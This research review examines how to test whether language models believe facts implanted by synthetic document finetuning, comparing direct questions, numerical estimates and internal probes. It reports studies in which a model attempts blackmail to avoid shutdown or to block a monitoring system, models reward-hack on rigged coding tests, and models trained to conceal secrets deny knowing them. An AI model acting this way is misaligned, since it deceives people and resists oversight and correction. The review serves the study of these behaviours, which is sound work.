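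In such scenarios, the pretending model supported the false fact much less often than the finetuned models did. This gap appeared for subtle technical falsehoods and for events before the knowledge cutoff. Finetuned models might still be pretending about egregious falsehoods, such as the cake claim.

Harm scenarios can mislead in both directions. A model may go along with a false claim it does not hold even when its answer would hurt someone, and a model that does hold the claim may refuse to use it because the question sounds dangerous.

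Slocum and colleagues examined whether a model could learn to pretend during finetuning without being told to. They trained a model on sample conversations whose system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend. When they removed that prompt for testing, the model no longer gave the false version. Disclaimers alone had much less effect. Documents that opened by saying they were synthetic text, inserted to make a model believe something false, still implanted the more plausible facts about as well as documents without the disclaimer.

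Their explanation is that when a model is told to pretend, training can change a separate character and leave the model's ordinary answers the same. If that's right, a finetuned model that uses 450°F in an ordinary conversation probably didn't learn that figure as part of a role. But the experiment tested models that were told to pretend, and a more capable model might start pretending on its own. The researchers found no sign of this when they first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning, and the technique was no less effective on a model that knew about it.

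### What probes of internal states found

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. It gives each statement a probability of being true:

p(true) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *h* is the list of numbers that makes up the model's state at the end of the statement. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training the probe on statements that the researchers know to be true or false.

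Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on 200 true and false statements about which categories real things belong to, such as companies and artists. They applied it to the true and false answers to multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact. They counted the implanting as successful only if the probe labelled the false answer true and the true answer false.

By the probe's measure, prompting worked about as well as finetuning on most kinds of fact. This is a problem for the probe, because the prompted models had abandoned the same sort of fact when questioned. They may represent the claim as true while the prompt supports it, or the probe may partly detect which answer suits the conversation. When the researchers added the warning about false training, the probe's readings fell further for prompted models than for finetuned ones, which fits either explanation.

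They also built an adversarial probe to search for any direction in the model's internal states that separates implanted falsehoods from truths.

1. Implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and choose 20 more topics to leave alone.
2. Train a probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 topics.
3. Test it on the remaining topic, and repeat until every topic has had its turn.

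The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed only ones that were already plausible before finetuning implanted them: all of the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

Slocum and colleagues caution that a model may represent a fact differently without disbelieving it. Their synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied on this difference. It also relied partly on internal features that respond to things being normal or conventional. They implanted true facts to keep the probe from detecting synthetic text instead of falsehood. Without those facts, the probe detected more of the events before the cutoff.

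Another of the probe's features responds to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon, and is harder to dismiss. If a model stores the cake claim the way it stores a hypothetical, it is doing something close to pretending that the claim is true.

### Salience, another route to a false positive

A model can also score well on an estimation probe because it has learned to mention the implanted subject often. Slocum and colleagues measured this tendency with questions that varied in how closely they related to the implanted fact. For the Relyvrio claim, they asked how drug regulators assess treatments for rare diseases, and how to write a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. They counted any mention of the drug, whether or not the model repeated the false claim. Models finetuned on synthetic documents alone mentioned the implanted subject much more often than the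 unmodified model.

A model can also appear to know secretly that an implanted claim is false when the claim's subject is merely salient. When the researchers told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was, some named the implanted subject. But they named it about as often when told that the information was true, so they were probably just naming whatever was most salient.

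| Remedy | Effect on unwanted mentions | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages | Fewer | More training |
| Also start each document with a marker that the model doesn't learn to predict | Fewer still | Little loss of the implanted fact |
| Use 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 | Far fewer | Weaker implanting |
| Penalise changes in how the model handles ordinary web pages | Fewer, if the penalty is very large | Less effective than the marker |

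No remedy removed the extra mentions entirely, so researchers still need to check how far salience explains a result. They could count how often 450°F appears in estimates where it makes no difference, such as the cost of delivery vans. Suppose it appears in 40% of the oven budgets. If it also appears in 30% of the van budgets, salience probably explains most of the oven mentions, but if it appears in only 2% of the van budgets, salience explains very little.

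### When the model names its source

A prompted model sometimes cites the prompt, which shows that it is going along with a claim, and Sutradhar and Roger count such responses as failures. They trained a model on 40 facts, with 500 documents per fact. It followed a new fact in 57% of responses, but only 32% of responses did so without citing the prompt. For the larger Qwen3.6-27B, counting responses that cited the prompt as failures cut the rate from about 90% to at most 20%, so at least three-quarters of its apparent successes cited the prompt.

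Whether a model names its source doesn't prove whether it believes a claim. People often say where they read something they believe, and a model can leave out the source of a claim it doesn't believe. Sutradhar and Roger are cautious about their own reinforcement learning stage for the second reason. That stage penalised citations in the written reasoning as well as in the answer, so the model could have learned to omit its source without coming to believe the claim.

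Their failed attempts show how easily this happens. An early version of the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The model then followed the fact 95% of the time, but on direct questions it cited the prompt in 78% to 93% of those responses. In another run, training collapsed and the model wrote almost no reasoning, yet its belief rate was 1.0.

Because they had trained against their main measure, they also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They used a Jacobian lens, which takes the internal state at a middle layer, approximates what the remaining layers would do with it, and lists the words it points towards. They counted terms such as "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, among the top ten words. These are the average counts just after the model has read the fact.

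| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to use any fact in the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to use any fact in the tag | False | 0.013 |

The original model's internal states appear to represent the fact as false, while those of the model trained on the tag do not. This is better evidence than the lack of citations, because the reward did not target internal states.

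The model may still have learned to stop checking what its prompt contains. Training weakened the signal even without the tag to trigger the effect. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt with no tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones.

Sutradhar and Roger also compared the lens with a test in which a user twice told the model that its answer was wrong. The original model kept to the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% after training on the tag and 55% after reinforcement learning. Models with fewer falsity words therefore kept to the false fact more often. But before reinforcement learning, the number of falsity words for a fact didn't predict whether the model would defend it (a correlation of 0.03). After reinforcement learning, the two were moderately correlated in the expected direction (−0.37).

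### Can any of these tests rule out role-play?

Some researchers argue that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that pretends to. Language models often play along when an implausible claim is stated as fact, even if nobody tells them to pretend. The model that Slocum and colleagues told to pretend scored high, which supports this objection, at least for direct questions.

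One reply is that ordinary test questions don't ask the model to pretend, and a test can be sound even if someone could rig it. This seems right for a model that nobody has tampered with. It is less convincing when researchers use the tests to choose between methods of implanting facts, because a method that induces role-play could score best. The prompted models may be an example, since Slocum and colleagues chose their system prompts by how well the prompts got the model to prefer the false description to the true one.

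The difference matters most for claims about the model's own situation. Sutradhar and Roger had Qwen3.6-27B act as an email assistant that learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. After their training, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 120 runs. When the tag described the deployment as real, it attempted blackmail in 8 of 120, which is not a clear change. They don't claim that the model believed the statement, since a model that merely went along with it might behave the same way.

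A stricter test would train the model to reveal what it knows. Researchers could implant 100 false facts, train the model to tell true from false on 50 of them, and test it on the other 50. If the model had recognised the implanted facts as false, a little training should be enough for it to identify the other 50 as false too. The adversarial probe applies much the same idea to the model's internal states instead of its answers, and most implanted facts failed it.

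### A belief that later training ignored

*Shallow Beliefs* tests an implanted belief by examining what happens when the model learns something new, in this case reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score without doing the work. Models that learn to do this sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Researchers can prevent this wider misbehavior by telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The study tested whether an implanted belief would have the same effect.

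The researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, totalling 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way to expose flaws. Slocum and colleagues used a tenth as many tokens for each fact. The finetuned model expressed the belief far more often than the original did when asked directly, when given practical tasks or questions about consequences, and when put under adversarial pressure, including a debate. It also judged its own reward hacking more favourably.

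Next, the researchers trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests that it could pass only by cheating. If the model took reward hacking to be compatible with good behaviour, learning to cheat shouldn't have made it behave worse elsewhere. But after this training, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for models without the documents.

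Part of the gap existed before the coding problems, because the documents alone had sharply raised the model's score in one scenario, where it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. Without that scenario, the finetuned model's score still rose from 0.298 to 0.432 as it learned to cheat, while the original model's rose only from 0.265 to 0.298. The belief did not protect the model and seems to have made the spread worse.

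Synthetic documents can affect what a model learns later. In a second experiment, the researchers used about 19,000 documents to link reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. After learning to cheat, this model gave consequentialist reasons much more often, but the original model did not. *Shallow Beliefs* suggests that finetuning can add a new association but does not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad actor. Most false facts in estimation studies, including the cake temperature, also have to override an old association.

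This result may not apply directly to cakes, because the claim that reward hacking is acceptable is closer to a value judgement than to a fact about ovens, and the study used one model and one training environment. The instruction that prevents the spread may also work because it is present during training, whatever the model believes. Even so, the model passed a wide set of belief tests that did not predict how it would respond to further training. The set contained no Fermi estimates, so it is unknown whether one would have exposed the problem. The most similar tests, the practical tasks and the questions about consequences, did not expose it.

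## What do estimates reveal that direct questions miss?

Estimates can reveal that a model states a fact but doesn't use it, or that it uses a fact it won't state. When a model does both or neither, an estimate mostly confirms what a simpler question has already shown. The value of estimation tasks therefore depends on how often models do one without the other. There are examples of all four combinations.

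| | Uses the fact in other tasks | Uses it less, or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| States the fact when asked | Models finetuned on varied documents about the fact | Models finetuned on paraphrases of one description |
| Doesn't state the fact | Models trained to hide what they have learned | Unmodified models, for most false facts |

Prompted models also belong in the top left, although many of them give up the fact when challenged.

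### Stating a fact without using it

The best evidence for this combination comes from an experiment in which Slocum and colleagues varied the diversity of the training documents. They always finetuned on 40,000 documents per fact, but generated them from as few as 1 or as many as 20,000 different prompts. Each prompt accounts for about two documents when there are 20,000 prompts and about 4,000 when there are 10, so many of the documents in the 10-prompt set are probably very alike. At the lowest setting, the documents were all paraphrases of the description of the false world, with no invented news articles or textbooks.

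| Test | Kind of test | Effect of more varied documents |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended question about the fact | Direct | Little |
| Choice between the true and false answers | Direct | Little |
| Choice between the two full descriptions | Direct | Little |
| Practical tasks | Indirect | Much more use of the fact |
| Questions about consequences | Indirect | Much more use of the fact |
| Fermi estimates | Indirect | Much more use of the fact |

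Slocum and colleagues published these results as curves, without printing the rates. They report that variety greatly improves performance on the three indirect tests taken together, so we know the direction of the effect for Fermi estimates but not its exact size.

The comparison kept the facts, the original model and the number of documents the same. Direct questions gave much the same results at every setting, so a researcher who asked only those would have concluded that 40,000 paraphrases work as well as 40,000 different documents.

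The scoring rule makes the Fermi result stronger than it may look. The Fermi judge marks an answer as ambiguous if it doesn't mention temperature, so a low rate for the cake claim would mean that the model was stating true details such as 350°F. On the questions about consequences, an answer that doesn't mention temperature counts as the true version, so a low rate could simply reflect that omission.

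Slocum and colleagues conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact with the rest of what it knows. That may be right, but more varied documents are also more likely to spell out the fact's consequences, and they could make the fact more salient. Researchers could rule out the first alternative explanation by removing every document that mentions the consequence they plan to ask about, and the second by asking control questions.

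*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar split for opinions. The researchers finetuned models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the sentiment of the models' answers to closely related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behaviour in practical tasks. Finetuning on liberal or conservative conversations had more effect on behaviour, including on a task that measured gender bias. Sentiment about factory farming can't be true or false, so this supports the general pattern more than any claim about estimates.

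Slocum and colleagues found that models usually adopt an implanted false fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but they measured this with direct questions. A model might need more documents, or more varied ones, before it uses the fact in a budget.

### When direct questions disagree with each other

A model that Slocum and colleagues trained on an inverse cube law of gravity shows a different kind of split. It used the law in physics problems but could pick it out as false in a text.

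Suppose we ask a model what a person who weighs 80 kg on the ground would weigh at a height of one Earth radius, twice as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is. The real inverse square law divides the weight by four, giving 20 kg, while an inverse cube law would divide it by eight, giving 10 kg. A model could answer 10 kg and still mark the inverse cube law wrong in someone else's essay.

The physics problems and the request for criticism both raised gravity directly, so this inconsistency could be found without an estimate. The request for criticism revealed more than the exoplanet estimates did. A researcher who saw only that the false law affected those estimates might have thought the belief was secure and missed the inconsistency.

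The wording of the question matters too. In some cases, models were moderately better at finding the falsehood when Slocum and colleagues attributed the text to another model rather than to the model itself. Choosing between full descriptions of the two worlds is also a demanding test, and neither prompted nor finetuned models did well on it for egregious facts.

So "direct questions" covers tests of very different difficulty. It would be unfair to compare an estimation probe only with the easiest of them.

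### Using a fact without stating it

A model can also deny something it knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to do this.

- One kind knows a secret word, such as "gold". It gives hints about the word but never says it.
- Another receives an instruction in a simple code, such as to reply in Polish. It follows the instruction but won't reveal what it was.
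- The third knows whether the user is a man or a woman. It gives advice to suit, but denies knowing.

The third is the most useful for thinking about estimates. The researchers finetuned Google's Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions that users might ask about themselves, on subjects such as health and lifestyle. Every answer suited a user of one gender without stating it, so the model had to infer the gender. Further examples trained the model to deny having this information. The researchers also mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, so that the secret wouldn't leave unrealistically strong traces inside the model.

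To check that the model had learned the secret, the researchers gave it questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. The original model did about as well as chance. The finetuned model did about as well as the original model given the gender in its prompt. But when asked for the user's gender, even "just between us", the finetuned model replied that it had no information about it.

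Cywiński and colleagues did not use numerical estimates, but a calorie estimate would work. Suppose a user says they are 40 years old, 170 cm tall and weigh 70 kg, and asks roughly how many calories they burn in a day at rest. The Mifflin-St Jeor equation, a standard formula for this, adds 5 for men and subtracts 161 for women.

Men: 10 × 70 + 6.25 × 170 − 5 × 40 + 5 ≈ 1,568

Women: 10 × 70 + 6.25 × 170 − 5 × 40 − 161 ≈ 1,402

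A model without information about the user's sex should ask for it or give both figures. If it answers 1,402, it has probably assumed the user is a woman, whatever its answer to a direct question. The two totals differ by only 12%, but a handful of answers might be enough to detect that difference because a formula leaves little room for scatter. Ordinary Fermi estimates vary so much that a researcher would need well over a thousand answers from each model. Researchers would still have to check that the original model doesn't assume a woman by default.

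Tasks may also work better than direct questions on a model that hides something because the model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret. Cywiński and colleagues also searched the models' internal states for the secrets, and they offer this explanation for why the search was less effective when the prompt asked for the secret outright. A model is more likely to draw on the secret in a task that depends on it.

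But direct questions can also be improved. The most effective methods in the study were to start an answer for the model, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue, or to have it write the user's next message instead of its own. For the gender and coded-instruction models, another language model that saw the results could identify the secret more than 90% of the time. These methods worked less well on the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed. They all require being able to write part of the conversation for the model, whereas anyone who can talk to a model can ask it for an estimate.

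The secrets in this study are also easy to uncover. The models learned to deny the fact but still used it. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that several turns of ordinary conversation might reveal the secrets. A model that was better at hiding could give the calorie figures for both sexes, so that neither the estimate nor the direct question would reveal anything.

Models can also conceal information without having been trained to do so for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* studies Qwen3 models, which are trained to censor politically sensitive topics. They often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests or the COVID-19 outbreak, but occasionally give correct ones, which indicates that they have the information. Repeating a direct question can therefore be enough to expose the inconsistency. An estimation question might expose it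 more often if it didn't trigger the censorship, but the paper doesn't test this.

According to *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a model that has read enough of someone's writing can usually infer their gender much better than chance, yet when asked directly it will say that it has no access to such information. The model may take the question to be about stored personal data, in which case its answer is correct and isn't concealment in any strong sense. It could still make a good guess if someone asked for one.

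### Do different prices for different names show a belief?

Researchers who audit models for bias use a method close to an estimation probe, asking for a number, such as a price or a salary, and changing only a person's name. In 2024, Alejandro Salinas, Amit Haim and Julian Nyarko asked GPT-4 and other models for advice involving named people, including in negotiations over the price of a car. The advice was systematically less favorable to people with names associated with women and racial minorities, and least favorable to those with names associated with Black women. The pattern held across 42 versions of the prompts. Including a relevant figure in the prompt could counteract the bias, while adding descriptive detail had inconsistent effects.

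A model asked whether someone's name should affect the price of a car would normally say no, so the audit reveals an influence on the model's numbers that a direct question about fairness would miss. This influence doesn't necessarily mean that the model believes something false, because at least three things could produce a lower salary figure for a woman's name.

- The model takes it to be true that women in this job are paid less, and predicts what an employer will offer.
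- It thinks that women should ask for less.
- Its training text contains lower figures near women's names, and it reproduces the pattern without relying on any claim about pay.

The first is a factual commitment, and in many jobs and countries it would be correct. Someone can hold it and still sincerely disavow bias, because a person can know about a pay gap and object to it. The second is a judgement about what people ought to do. The third is only an association, much like the one that led men to find a face more attractive when its pupils were enlarged, though they couldn't say why.

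The effect of adding a figure suggests that the name matters most when the model has little other information. It doesn't show whether the model's guess is based on a fact or an association, because better information should override either kind of guess.

Comparing the model's advice with its direct answers would help more. Suppose a model says men in a certain job earn $100,000 on average and women earn $95,000. It then advises a man to ask for $110,000 and a woman with the same experience to ask for $98,000. The stated pay difference is 5%, so it can't fully explain the gap in the advice, which is about 11%. If the two gaps matched, and the advice changed when the prompt supplied different pay statistics, it would be more reasonable to say the model was relying on a fact.

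An estimation probe for the cake claim avoids much of this difficulty because the researcher can look in the text for either of two definite versions of one fact. A salary audit usually has no such pair. It provides good evidence of unequal treatment, which auditors want to detect, but weaker evidence about what a model takes to be true.

### Comparing the value a model states with the value it uses

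For ordinary knowledge, the most informative comparison may be between the number a model gives when asked directly for a factor and the number it uses for that factor in a calculation. The studies of implanted facts don't make this comparison. A simple experiment to do so would have four steps.

1. Ask for the factor on its own, many times. For example, how many litres of water does a student use in a day at school?
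2. In separate conversations, ask for an estimate that needs the factor, such as a school's weekly water use.
3. Extract the value the model writes down for the factor in each estimate.
4. Compare the two averages on a logarithmic scale.

If the model says 50 litres when asked but uses 18 in its estimates, the gap is as follows.

log₁₀(50 ÷ 18) ≈ 0.44

If both kinds of answers vary by half an order of magnitude, the researcher needs about 20 of each to detect a gap of this size reliably. Single factors may vary less than whole estimates, in which case fewer answers would be enough.

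The conversations have to be separate, because a model that has just answered 50 litres will probably reuse that figure. The two questions must also cover the same quantity. If the first is about "a student" and the model's answer covers the student's whole day, including showers at home, then 50 and 18 could both be sensible. Many apparent contradictions are probably differences of definition like this one.

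In related work published in 2025, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested whether models' forecasts fit together by asking about logically connected outcomes. A model that gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election is inconsistent, and someone could make a sure profit by betting against it. The models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate.

This checks coherence, but it compares one stated answer with another. A model could give consistent probabilities when asked and use different ones when planning. If its answers are inconsistent, the check doesn't show which of them the model would rely on. Comparing the values a model states with the values it uses would address both problems, and the researcher wouldn't need to know the true value.

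### How the methods compare

Estimates can serve as evidence in two ways, through the facts in their text and through the final number, and these have different strengths.

| | Direct question | Estimate, judged by its text | Estimate, judged by its number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | High if the model is willing to state the fact | Depends on whether the model mentions the fact | Low, unless the fact changes the total a great deal |
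| False positives | Reciting or playing along | Salience, playing along, and details copied from training documents | Anything else that shifts the total |
| Cost | One short answer | A long answer and a judge model to read it | Tens to thousands of answers from each of two models |
| Scoring | Easy for multiple choice | Hard, with many ambiguous responses | Easy to read off, hard to interpret |
| Resistance to concealment | Poor if the model has learned to deny the fact | Better, if the model doesn't recognise the connection | Better still, because the fact can have an effect without appearing in the text |

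One advantage of direct questions is that they are specific. When a model answers 450°F to a question about cakes, a wrong guess about something else, such as the price of ovens, can't explain the answer. Direct questions also take little work to run. Slocum and colleagues had 40 two-option questions for each fact, and a model can answer each with one letter that a simple program can mark.

Direct questions are also easy to vary. When Slocum and colleagues translated their open-ended questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, the finetuned models gave the false version about as often as in English, although all the training documents were in English. Adding up to ten distracting clauses around the question made no difference either. These results rule out the simplest kind of automatic response, a stock answer triggered by a familiar string of English words. They don't show that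 a model uses the fact, and a model trained only on paraphrases might pass the same tests.

A direct question can also reveal a fact that the researcher didn't know to look for. Slocum and colleagues found that finetuned models often named the implanted fact when asked whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs. To write an estimation probe for the cake claim, a researcher must already suspect that something is wrong with the model's view of cakes. The direct question worked partly because the synthetic documents kept describing their facts as surprising, so it would probably work less well on a false belief that the training text treated as ordinary.

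Apart from denial and recitation, the main weakness of direct questions is that a model may answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* gives an example, though it concerns users' beliefs and not the model's own. It tested whether nine models could acknowledge that a user believed something false, and the models often checked the claim instead. Telling them not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 51% to 88%. Researchers who ask a model what it takes to be true should therefore try several wordings before drawing a conclusion.

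Some tests fall between estimates and direct questions. Slocum and colleagues asked models to rate how realistic 40 of the synthetic documents looked. The original Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as highly artificial. Finetuned models gave higher ratings to documents about their own implanted fact, and for the Kansas vote and the approval of Relyvrio, they sometimes rated those documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. The test produces a number that a program can read, and it doesn't ask the model whether the claim is true. But the finetuned models had trained on this kind of document, so their higher ratings may reflect familiarity with the style, whether or not they took the implanted fact to be true.

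### Which to use

Direct questions work better for screening many facts, for checking whether implanting a fact had any effect at all, and for facts that affect few quantities. For example, one false fact in the study by Slocum and colleagues is that Jedek, a language spoken in Malaysia, died out in 2022. It's hard to think of a budget that depends on this, and asking for an estimate that does, such as the number of people who speak Jedek at home, is almost the same as asking directly whether the language died out.

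Estimates are worth the extra effort when the researcher needs the model to act on the fact, or has reason to distrust its direct answers. In the variety experiment, models that were nearly indistinguishable under direct questioning differed greatly in how often they used the same fact. When direct answers are in doubt, the model shouldn't be able to tell what the question is testing, which is a reason to use remote questions even though they produce many ambiguous responses.

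A sensible procedure is to ask direct questions about every fact, then use estimates to test those that matter most. The estimates should cover some facts the model denies as well as facts it states. Testing only the facts it states can show that the model recites a fact without using it, but not that it uses a fact it denies.

Suppose researchers train a model on documents stating that it is in real use and that nobody is testing it. Asked whether this is a test, the model might answer no because the documents said so. The researchers could also give it an email to send to a company's customers and ask how many support calls to expect the next day. If it answers that there will be none because the customers aren't real, it has applied the claim to the direct question but not to the estimate. A plausible number would be less informative, since a model that suspected a test might also give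 one.
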